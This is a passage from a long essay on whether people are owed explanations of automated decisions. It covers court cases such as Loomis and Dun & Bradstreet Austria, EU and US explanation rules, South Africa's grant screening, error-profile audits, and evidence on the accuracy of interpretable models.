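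Glenn Rodríguez's parole hearing can illustrate the idea. A board that sees only a high score can't tell whether the score reflects violent behavior or one official's opinion on question 19. If the board refuses parole on that basis, it has arguably failed to consider Rodríguez himself, even if the score is right. He would have this complaint even if an explanation were of no use to him. But a board might consider every prisoner conscientiously and still predict less accurately than the machine, so anyone who uses this argument must hold that proper consideration is worth some loss of accuracy.

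Chesterman separates three problems with opaque decisions. Such decisions may be worse than they need to be, because nobody can scrutinize and improve them. They may conceal reliance on forbidden grounds such as race. Some may be illegitimate, because the way a court or official reaches a decision matters as much as the result. If a system were accurate and fair, only the last problem would remain.

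He argues for this by contrasting medicine with law. He accepts, as London does, that good trial results can be enough in medicine. Courts also use probabilities, for instance when they ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, but they are supposed to answer from the evidence in that case, without forecasting from a larger set of cases. A judge must also give reasons, and failing to do so can itself be a ground of appeal. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis gave three reasons for refusing probation: the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. Loomis could contest the first two, but he had no way to examine how the program had produced the scores.

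Juries are a difficult case for this argument because they convict people of serious crimes without giving reasons, an exception Chesterman acknowledges. Perhaps a verdict is legitimate because twelve citizens heard the evidence in open court. If so, legitimacy depends on a procedure that people have reason to accept, and stated reasons are one common part of such a procedure. The jury's exemption would not by itself justify exempting a machine.

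### The case against a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right. They consider explanations of single decisions, explanations that citizens are said to owe one another as members of a democracy, and explanations of a whole automated system. They say a right to each kind is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to get what its defenders want. They also object to singling out automated decisions, since governments base many other policies on complicated science without explaining it to each person affected.

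Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one. Their rarity probably varies a great deal. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food-assistance denials are wrong. If that is correct, many people have a mistake that an explanation could help them find. An audit of a random sample can show that the agency makes too many mistakes, but it won't catch one in Joan Pruitt's case unless her file is in the sample. She is the person most likely to know that her brother's money was a loan, but she'll mention it only if she knows that it matters.

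In the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that informed self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy, they argue, only if it is true and can be independently checked. But in some decisions, nobody can list the right criteria in advance. An employer choosing a research director may recognize promise in an unusual career that no checklist would have covered. If she had to give detailed reasons that outsiders could verify, she might favor criteria that are easy to defend, such as years of experience, and make worse choices. Cordasco and Véliz accept that legality, fairness or trust may still require detailed explanations in particular cases.

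Their argument is weak in Pruitt's case, because the heating program's criteria are already written down. It is much stronger against Vaassen's student. If GOV-1 does find good officials by combining hundreds of small clues, a short list of what it rewards may be false, and a true list may be useless to her.

The burden of giving reasons also outweighs the benefit in some simple cases. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed passing a red light, who needs only a short description of what the camera recorded.

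*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu 2026) argues that explanation is often irrelevant. If a hospital's model predicts when patients will die, explaining the calculation doesn't settle whether a patient should hear the prediction. The paper also imagines a transparent, otherwise fair program for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Understanding this program would make people trust it less, so the paper concludes that understanding isn't enough for trust. That is correct, but the example also supports giving people reasons, because the patients are right to distrust the program and can do so only because they know about the car.

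Stefan Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, answers critics who care only about results by arguing that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when a person has the final say. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with help from a program that was right 86% of the time. The program didn't improve their accuracy because they usually kept their own answer when the program's was different. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because the better system led them to put in less effort.

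These studies show that people rely on AI badly, which is a problem for anyone who defends a system by its accuracy alone. They don't show that explanations would make people rely on it better, and Buijsman accepts that current explanations usually don't give people what they need.

The claim to reasons looks strongest when people can't avoid the institution, it applies settled rules, and the affected person knows facts it lacks. Opponents have their strongest case when the criteria are open-ended, or when money spent on explanations would prevent more mistakes if spent on audits. Neither side has measured how often each situation occurs. The arguments from consideration and legitimacy depend less on such measurements, but they are also less useful for deciding what a refusal letter should contain.

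### Decisions that should stay with people

Some people go further and conclude that machines should not make certain decisions at all, however well they can explain them. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on October 30 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could make it harder to see which people are responsible (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026).

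Overseeing a decision can involve much less than making it. The reviewer who approved the refusal of Pruitt's claim was overseeing the agent, even if she read only its summary. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka (2026) argues on secular grounds for the stronger demand that a person make the decision.

Susienka bases her argument on recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. She argues that when a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires another person to "bear the moral weight", meaning that a judge or doctor must endorse the decision for this particular defendant or patient, understanding what it will do to their life. She holds that an AI system can't do this because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. In her view, a defendant sentenced by a machine doesn't get something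 he is owed, even if every human expert would have chosen the same sentence.

Her second argument is about the people who hand decisions over. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may begin to ask whether the law requiring it is good. If a machine applies the law, fewer people have to face that question, and citizens may gradually lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society.

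Susienka does not think letting a person override the machine is enough, because she expects that officials under pressure to be efficient would rarely do it. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such officials can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. Buijsman reaches a compatible view through a different argument. He would avoid uses of AI that reduce people to checking its outputs, but would allow opaque systems to help in other ways if a person can still explain the final decision without referring to how the system works.

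A right to a human decision can't guarantee that the human will pay attention. A judge with forty cases to hear before lunch may give each defendant less thought than Susienka's argument requires. The right could also lead to more mistakes. Suppose judges wrongly detain 100 of every 1,000 defendants, and a machine would wrongly detain 60. Keeping the judges would mean 40 more wrongful detentions per 1,000 defendants, and many of those people would presumably give up recognition to go home. Susienka's argument gives a reason to regret handing the decision to the machine, but it doesn't establish that the loss of recognition is worse than 40 wrongful detentions. Her case is much stronger where people and machines make about the same number of mistakes, or where nobody can say what a mistake would be. She leaves public debate to settle which decisions the right should cover.

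### The woman refused a phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to some information about automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision under a contract or with a person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the non-binding preamble, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had a right to one. Vaassen, writing in 2022, thought the regulation did not provide what his argument required.

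The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 27, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company replied that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

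The credit-scoring company had told CK little beyond her score and the fact that certain social and demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". That score suggested that her credit was very good, yet the phone company had turned her down because of the assessment it used. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the scoring company had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When CK challenged this, another court appointed an expert, who said the scoring company should give her her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted it to supply other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her.

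The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. It must do this even if the calculation is complex. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The Court reasoned that the right exists so that people can challenge decisions, which they can't do without understanding the reasons.

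The Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The Court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

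The judgment gives people most of what Vaassen asks for, though only after the decision, and less of what Vredenburgh wants. If Dun & Bradstreet had marked CK down for her address, it would have to tell her so, but the judgment doesn't require it to show that an address is a sensible measure of whether someone will pay €10 a month.

### Other duties to explain

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, policing and public benefits. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right still applies when an official signs off on the decision, because the decision doesn't have to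 be solely automated. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for these uses. The proposal would not change the date for Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, and the right in Article 86 depends on that definition.

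*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that the rights in both European laws are reassuring but misleading, because machine reasoning differs too deeply from legal reasoning. This objection is serious if people expect a model to have reasons like a judge's, but less so for the what-if statements the Court suggested, since a company can test those by changing the data and running the model again.

American law has a narrower and more practical rule for credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It can't say only that she failed to reach the required score. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, often from a standard set. One such reason is that her card balances are too high compared with her credit limits. The lender must have used the reasons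 it gives, but it doesn't have to say how much each one counted or what change would have been enough. An applicant who reads that her balances are too high knows roughly what to work on, but not whether paying off $500 would help.

### The Court's test and Joan Pruitt's claim

Suppose Pruitt had made her heating claim in an EU country. The agency could say that the refusal was not solely automated, because a human reviewer signed it. The *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023 weakens that defense. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right where a lender "draws strongly" on it. If Pruitt's reviewer approves nearly everything the agent recommends, a court could treat the agent's recommendation the same way, although *SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company sold to another. Pruitt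 could also invoke Article 86, which covers decisions that people make with a system's help.

The agency could then send Pruitt the whole log, including the instructions, the search results, the model's reasoning and the calculation, but the Court rejected this kind of detailed description of every step. The language model's weights would be even less useful to her than a credit formula was to CK.

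A short letter would be much more useful to her. In it, the agency could explain that it counted two $300 transfers from her brother as regular support, which put her income $80 over the limit, and that she would have qualified if the transfers had been loans. She would then know which data the agency used, which rule it applied and what evidence to send.

The letter must also be true. The agency could check it with the repeated runs suggested earlier, ten with a note about the loans and ten without. If the agent approves Pruitt every time with the note and refuses her every time without it, the letter's statement about the loans is well supported. But the agent's search had missed the manual's paragraph on family loans. If it keeps missing that paragraph, the agent may still count the money as income and refuse her in, say, six of the ten runs with the note. The letter would then be wrong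 about how the agent behaves, even though it described the program's rules correctly. It would fail the Court's test, which requires the procedure "actually applied", and Pruitt would have no way of knowing.

Even ten approvals out of ten would support only the what-if statement. They would not show that the log's sentence about "regular support" led the agent to refuse her the first time. An agency that can't establish this could change who makes the decision, along the lines Buijsman recommends. The agent would find the transfers and the relevant paragraphs, and an official would decide whether the money was a loan before seeing any recommendation. The official might still misreport her reasons, as people often do, but Pruitt could question her about them and show her the brother's letter.

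## The case that secrecy is the larger obstacle

An official may know exactly why she refused a claim but have orders not to explain it. The Home Office would not release the prompts behind its asylum tools, although a prompt is ordinary text that anyone can read. The owner of COMPAS keeps its calculation secret, although a statistician could probably follow it. Some lawyers therefore think that complexity gets too much of the blame, and that much of the opacity people encounter is deliberate.

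In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) base this argument on an idea from economics. A homeowner can't see inside her finished walls, so her builder can save money on the wiring. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, using "agent" for anyone who acts on another's behalf. Cofone and Strandburg compare the public to the homeowner, and the developers and deployers of decision systems to the builder. The comparison fits courts and agencies easily, since they use powers that the public gave them. Cofone and Strandburg also include private lenders and employers, because laws against discrimination give them duties to the public. The comparison fits these companies less well, since their managers also answer to shareholders, and Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that people disagree about how far such duties go.

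A deployer can fail the public without meaning any harm. It may spend too little on accuracy because outsiders can't tell how much better it could have done. It may also work hardest to prevent the mistakes that get it into trouble. Newspapers will report that a court released a man who then committed a murder, but rarely that a court detained somebody needlessly. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen. They cite a finding that 99.4% to 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. Police departments complain when such a program misses a crime, while the people it wrongly flags have no say in whether the department buys it.

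Automation doesn't remove these interests, because somebody still chooses the training data and decides what the system should predict. Amazon's recruiters once made biased choices one applicant at a time. The résumé screener turned those choices into a single design decision, which outsiders were even less likely to see.

### Trade secrets

Companies defend secrecy by saying that rivals would otherwise copy their systems, and that nobody would then pay to develop new ones. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this has some force only when a company develops a product at its own risk and sells it to many customers, as the owner of COMPAS does. If a government builds its own system, the public has already paid for it and there are no rivals. If a company builds a system to order, it can include its development costs in the price.

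Secrecy may protect a risk score for much longer than the company that built it needs to recover its costs. Trade secret law normally lets a rival buy a product and take it apart. Nobody can do this with a risk score, because its results are scattered among thousands of people who each see only their own. The deployer may also hold the only data from which a rival could build a competing version. Buyers struggle to judge the product too. A county can't check the score's predictions about the people it detains, so a poor product can sell as well as a good one.

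In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence even though the method behind his COMPAS score was secret. It reasoned that he could check his criminal record and his own answers for mistakes, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court required a written warning whenever a judge receives COMPAS scores. The warning must mention that the company treats its method as proprietary, and that some studies have raised the question of whether the scores overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

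Warning a judge that she can't check something doesn't help her check it. The court's point about Loomis's answers is also weaker than it looks, because Glenn Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form that same year and still couldn't show how much it mattered. The court could have used a protective order, which judges often issue to let the other side's lawyers and experts examine a trade secret while forbidding them to pass it on. An expert working for Loomis could then have tested, without revealing anything to competitors, whether being male raised his score.

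### When people can game a system

Deployers also say that people would cheat if they knew the criteria. Cofone and Strandburg reserve the word "gaming" for behavior that makes people look more eligible than they are. A job applicant who invents work experience is gaming, but one who learns that the employer wants a certain software skill and takes a course in it has become a better candidate. A woman who removes signs of her sex from her résumé because she knows the program marks women down is correcting the program's mistake. Keeping the criteria secret prevents gaming, but it also prevents the other two responses.

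Disclosure makes gaming a serious risk only if four conditions hold:

1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the deployer really wants to know.
2. The information disclosed concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they would gain.
4. The change improves their result without making them any more eligible.

Many facts about a system fail the second condition. Defendants can't change their age or past convictions, so the owner of COMPAS could publish the weights for both without helping anyone cheat. Defendants also can't change the training data or which outcome the system predicts. But a defendant who knew which interview answers lowered his score might give them even if they were false.

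Accurate measures are usually hard to game as well. Suppose a charity wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. If it looks for applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, it can safely announce the rule, because hardly anyone would do that much unpaid work just to get the job. If it accepts a single ten-hour stint, people will game the rule, but a stint that short was already a poor sign of devotion. Some accurate measures are easy to game, however. Police may know that only members of a gang use a certain house, which makes entering it an excellent sign of membership until the gang learns what the police know and moves.

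In Joan Pruitt's case, the answer depends on what the agency discloses. A transfer from a relative is an imperfect sign of regular support. If the agency announced that it ignored any transfer labeled "loan", claimants could easily add the label, and some would add it to gifts. All four conditions would hold. If it instead announced that loans don't count as income and that it accepts a signed letter and a record of repayments as proof, cheating would take more effort and carry more risk. Pruitt, whose transfers may have been loans, would also learn what to send.

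The fear of gaming is sometimes justified. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who used online forums to organize against the company's software. They accept that a secret, gameable measure can occasionally be the best one available, if a better one would cost too much. They also warn that richer or better-connected people may be the most effective at exploiting a published rule. But a deployer is a poor judge of the risk. An agency must pay every claim it approves, including those that succeed because people used the published rules to correct a mistake, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger of publishing its rules.

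### The claim that nobody could understand it anyway

A deployer can also argue that there is no point in disclosing a model that even experts can't follow. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the deployer chose that model, and that a simpler one would often have done nearly as well. They add that even if a simpler model would have done much worse, the owner of a complicated one can still say what it predicts, what data it learned from and how it performed in tests.

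Those facts can be enough to expose a serious fault. Anyone who knew that the program for allocating extra care predicted medical spending could have asked, without seeing its weights, whether spending reflected need. Patients questioned the five-year limit in the British liver score in the same way.

### Reading the pattern of mistakes

Outsiders need a way to tell whether a claim of secrecy is honest or just convenient. Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with the system's "error profile", which shows how often it makes each kind of mistake and how those mistakes fall on different groups. Disclosing this wouldn't let a rival copy the model or help an applicant cheat, so neither of the usual excuses for secrecy applies.

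Suppose Pruitt's agency asks experienced officials to decide 2,000 of the agent's claims again from scratch, 1,000 from two-parent households and 1,000 from single parents like her. They find that 600 claimants in each group were eligible.

| | Two-parent households | Single parents |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claimants | 600 | 600 |
| Wrongly refused | 30 (5%) | 90 (15%) |
| Ineligible claimants | 400 | 400 |
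| Wrongly approved | 70 (17.5%) | 10 (2.5%) |
| All mistakes per 1,000 claims | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

The agency could truthfully announce that its agent is right 90% of the time for both groups. But an eligible single parent is three times as likely to be refused as an eligible couple, while an ineligible couple is seven times as likely to get money as an ineligible single parent. COMPAS showed a similar pattern. Its overall error rates were close for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

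Cofone and Strandburg think that refusing food aid to a family that needs it almost certainly does more harm than giving it to one that doesn't. An agency that shared this view, and couldn't afford a more accurate system, would accept more wrongful approvals to get fewer wrongful refusals. The agent does this for couples but does the opposite for single parents. Wrongful refusals also save the agency money, which gives outsiders another reason to ask about them.

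A lopsided table doesn't prove that anyone behaved badly. The agency may have less information about single parents, or their incomes may be harder to verify. Statisticians who studied the COMPAS dispute proved that if one group is rearrested more often than another, an imperfect score can't mean the same thing for both groups and also have equal error rates. Cofone and Strandburg avoid some of this difficulty by using the pattern only as a reason to investigate. That limit is sensible, but it leaves open how large a gap should prompt an investigation, which they say depends on the setting.

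Reviewers also have to know the right answers. Officials can decide a benefit claim again, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The sample must also be large enough. If the officials had reviewed only 20 eligible claims from each group, they would have expected one wrongful refusal among the couples and three among the single parents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

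When error rates are missing, Cofone and Strandburg would look at the results. Pruitt's agency approved 64% of couples and 52% of single parents, and it could count those approvals without knowing which were correct. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest that regulators might reasonably stop a deployer from using a system if it can't say how often the system is wrong about people's livelihoods.

### What the agency would have to disclose, and to whom

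Under their proposal, a table like this one would create a presumption that something is wrong, and the agency would have to rebut it. The agency might show, for example, that single parents' claims involve more undocumented income and that checking it properly would cost more than the program pays out. If the agency could not rebut the presumption, it would have to disclose more, in stages, until somebody could find the cause.

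Each stage can have a different audience. The public would get the table, the rule on support from relatives and a description of the cases used to test the agent. An independent auditor could also see the agent's instructions and logs, and run the agent on altered claims. The auditor might find that the search usually misses the paragraph on family loans, an error that would hurt single parents most if they borrow from relatives more often. If Pruitt sued, her lawyer could see the vendor's material under a protective order. The vendor could object to publishing its instructions, but would have much less reason to object to showing them to an auditor who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

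These go-betweens have interests of their own. An auditor paid by the vendor may want to be hired again, and a regulator may grow close to the companies it supervises. Cofone and Strandburg see no perfect solution. They recommend attention to who funds auditors, and suggest that groups representing claimants should perhaps have a legal duty of loyalty to those claimants. An auditor of a benefits agent would also need to understand both language models and benefits law, and few people do.

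### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's government has spent much of the past two years in court defending the automated system that screens applications for its Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant, created in May 2020 for adults with almost no income, now pays R370 a month (about $23) to some eight million people. The system checks each application against government databases and the applicant's bank account. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court judgment on the system, records that under rules from April 2022 the bank check overrode the databases whenever the two conflicted.

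The bank check made the same kind of mistake that Pruitt's agent may have made. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a temporary loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Even an applicant who knew this could do little about it, because the rules barred new evidence on appeal. A woman whose brother had lent her money, for example, could not send a letter from him confirming the loan.

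Between March and April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new digital process, but the rules that introduced it also cut the income limit from R595 a month to R350, so the software can't account for all of the fall. Twala attributes it to the stricter criteria as a whole.

In January 2025 the court found several of the rules unconstitutional. Fasken (2025), a law firm, reports that the court criticized outdated databases and blunt means tests, and required the government to let people submit new evidence on appeal. The government had already conceded in court that its appeal process was too narrow. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organizations that brought the case, says the judge also rebuked the National Treasury for imposing unlawful requirements to limit spending. If so, the case closely fits Cofone and Strandburg's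 account, since the government saved money each time the software wrongly refused someone.

The government appealed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organizations told the appeal judges that the database checks had a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion and that officials rejected 99% of appeals. The Treasury argued that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, *South Africa*, 2026). A government may decide that it can't afford a larger grant, but it can make that argument openly in a budget without using software that saves money by mistaking loans for income.

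The appeal judges heard the case on August 25, 2026 and had not ruled three months later. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the government has put its plan for a permanent income grant on hold until they rule.

The applicants' main difficulty with this system was that they couldn't correct the record. Every part of the system was simple enough to understand, and the most important rules were in published regulations, so it wasn't wholly secret. The case is therefore better evidence that deployers have interests of their own than that secrecy is the main problem.

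### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The American insurer UnitedHealth has faced a lawsuit since November 2023 over nH Predict, an algorithm used in older patients' care after they leave the hospital. The plaintiffs say the company relied on it to cut off care that patients' doctors thought they needed. UnitedHealth has said the tool only helps to plan care and doesn't decide what the insurance covers. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement without the company's internal records.

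*Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over documents about the algorithm. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reported in late September that the case had survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information. A lawsuit can therefore overcome secrecy, but this one took more than two years to produce that order, and a patient recovering from a fall needs to know within days whether her insurer will keep paying.

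The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the claim denials that patients appealed were reversed. Potter describes social media posts that turned this into a claim that an AI had "a 90% error rate". Appeals can't support that figure, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. If 1,000 claims were denied and patients appealed ten and won nine, the other 990 denials might be mostly right or mostly wrong.

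In South Africa officials rejected nearly all appeals, and in this case the insurer allegedly lost nearly all of them. Critics cite both figures as evidence of a bad system, and both groups may be right. An appeal that allows no new evidence will tend to repeat the original mistake, and a fair appeal will correct it only for the few people who ask. To find out how often either system was wrong, somebody would have to re-decide a random sample of its refusals.

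### Models that deployers rent

Language-model agents add another company to the chain. Pruitt's agency bought its agent from a vendor, and the vendor probably rents the underlying model from a developer. The vendor only sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, so neither it nor the agency can inspect the model's weights. Cofone and Strandburg note that some developers' terms of use also forbid customers from trying to work out how the models function. The vendor can therefore honestly tell Pruitt that it doesn't know why the model treated her brother's money as income. The developer has the weights, but it doesn't know who Pruitt is and has no obligation to her.

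Developers vary widely in what they publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores them out of 100. In December 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, though changes to some of the questions may explain part of the fall. Developers were especially secretive about their training data and how people use their models after release, both of which an agency would want to know about.

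The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 finished agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. A public body that buys one of these agents may have to test it itself.

Some developers also withhold the chain of thought. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. This is a stronger trade-secret claim than most, because a rival could train a model on large amounts of such text. But a rival would learn almost nothing from the few hundred words about Pruitt's claim. The developer could give the agency or an auditor the reasoning behind a contested decision and still refuse to release reasoning in bulk. Without that release, the sentence about "regular support" in Pruitt's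 log might be only a summary of what the model wrote.

Cofone and Strandburg intend their proposal to cover agents too, although they admit that error profiles come from systems that predict or classify. A benefits agent is fairly easy to assess, because it ends by approving or refusing a claim, and the agency can fill in the table without the developer's help. An agent that summarizes asylum interviews is harder to assess, because it doesn't refuse anyone, and two careful readers may disagree about whether leaving out a detail was a mistake.

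### What full disclosure would leave unexplained

Critics of this view can point out that several developers publish the weights of their large language models for anyone to download. Suppose Pruitt's agency used one of these models and also published the agent's instructions, its search program and, with her permission, the whole log. Hardly anything would remain secret, but a reader still couldn't tell from billions of weights why the model took two transfers as a sign of regular support. Publishing the training data wouldn't help either, since no one could trace that judgment through trillions of words.

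For this reason, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, asks for more than disclosure. Its *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) calls transparency a beginning and says that systems behind consequential government decisions must also be interpretable, explainable and auditable. It adds that many of the most popular kinds of AI do not meet these requirements.

Cofone and Strandburg could accept all this, because they want disclosure mainly to judge institutions. Secrecy is the main obstacle for someone who wants to know whether the agency treats single parents badly, since the table shows this even if no one understands the model. It is a smaller part of the problem for Pruitt, who wants to know why the agency refused her.

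Open weights would still give her expert a better chance of finding out. He could keep a copy of the exact version that handled her claim, run it hundreds of times with small changes to her file, and record the activations each time. With a rented model, he can rerun her claim only while the developer keeps that version running, and only the developer can record the activations.

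## How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Deployers who choose a model nobody can follow usually defend the choice by saying that the model makes fewer mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a simpler model would often have done nearly as well, and Rudin's proposed mandate applies only where a readable model performs equally well. How far either point applies depends on how many extra mistakes the best readable model makes on the same cases. Researchers have measured this for arrests, loans and many other outcomes, and the results depend heavily on the kind of input the model uses.

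### The famous curve

People often draw the supposed tradeoff between accuracy and readability as a chart, with accuracy on the vertical axis, explainability on the horizontal axis, and methods on a downward slope from deep neural networks to decision trees. The best-known version comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which in 2016 offered funding for work on making AI easier to explain. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserts an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability but gives no measurements of it. The program's manager showed applicants the chart the next day in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). He marked the explainability axis "notional" and put no numbers on either axis. He was illustrating the agency's goal of funding methods that would be easier to explain and still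 accurate.

Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep network and conclude that readable models are less accurate. DARPA's own managers, Gunning and Aha, were fairly careful about the chart. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, they call it a "notional graph" and write only that there "seems to be" a tension between accuracy and explainability.

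Other people have treated the slope as a finding. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, includes its own version of the chart and states that accuracy generally falls as explainability rises. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, repeats a complaint that nobody had formally studied how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable.

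### Arrests, loans and evictions

The most thoroughly studied example is the Florida data on reoffending. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares COMPAS with short rule lists like the one Marcus Hale's lawyer read, using the records of 6,907 people in Broward County. The researchers divided the records into ten parts, had the CORELS program learn a list from nine, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. That is a difference of three or four people in a test group of 692, much smaller than the variation between groups.

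Neither result is impressive. About 46% of these people were charged with a new crime within two years, so predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

Seven of the ten rounds produced lists like the one quoted earlier, and the other three added a line that predicts arrest for anyone aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offenses. The imagined list that would have counted against Hale therefore closely resembles real ones.

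Even shorter models do about as well. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. The formula was right 67% of the time (GCN, 2018). They also gave people recruited online short descriptions of 1,000 defendants and pooled their guesses about who would reoffend. The pooled guesses were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Farid thinks COMPAS's accuracy has hit a ceiling.

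Algorithms can still predict recidivism better than strangers do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people did not learn after each guess whether they had been right, and judges rarely learn this quickly. This gives courts a reason to use some formula, but not to prefer an opaque one.

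COMPAS is also a weak benchmark. Rudin notes that experts designed it without standard machine learning, so a rule list that matches its accuracy could still be less accurate than a good modern black box. But the CORELS researchers also tested their lists against eight other methods, including random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, and found the lists competitive. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of studies on reoffending, found that random forests did about as well as logistic regression, the weighted-sum method behind many readable scores.

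Accuracy can be the wrong measure. The CORELS team also studied 325,800 cases in which New York police stopped someone on suspicion of carrying a weapon and then frisked or searched them. Officers found a weapon in only 3.3% of these searches, so a model that always predicted "no weapon" would be almost 97% accurate but would never find one. The team instead measured how many of the weapons a rule list would have found and how many searches it would have required. Their lists of about three to five rules would have found at least 40% of the weapons with fewer than a quarter of the searches.

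In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that required entrants to build a black box that predicted who would fail to repay a loan, and then to explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, which a person can read curve by curve. Rudin reports that readable models and black boxes with added explanations performed equally well on FICO's data. The organizers had not expected anyone to manage the task with a readable model, but FICO gave the team its Recognition Prize.

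Some outcomes defeat every kind of model. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, collected predictions from 160 teams of researchers who all worked from the same records of 4,242 American families. The records contained 12,942 facts about each family, gathered from a child's birth to the age of nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers scored them on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using this measure:

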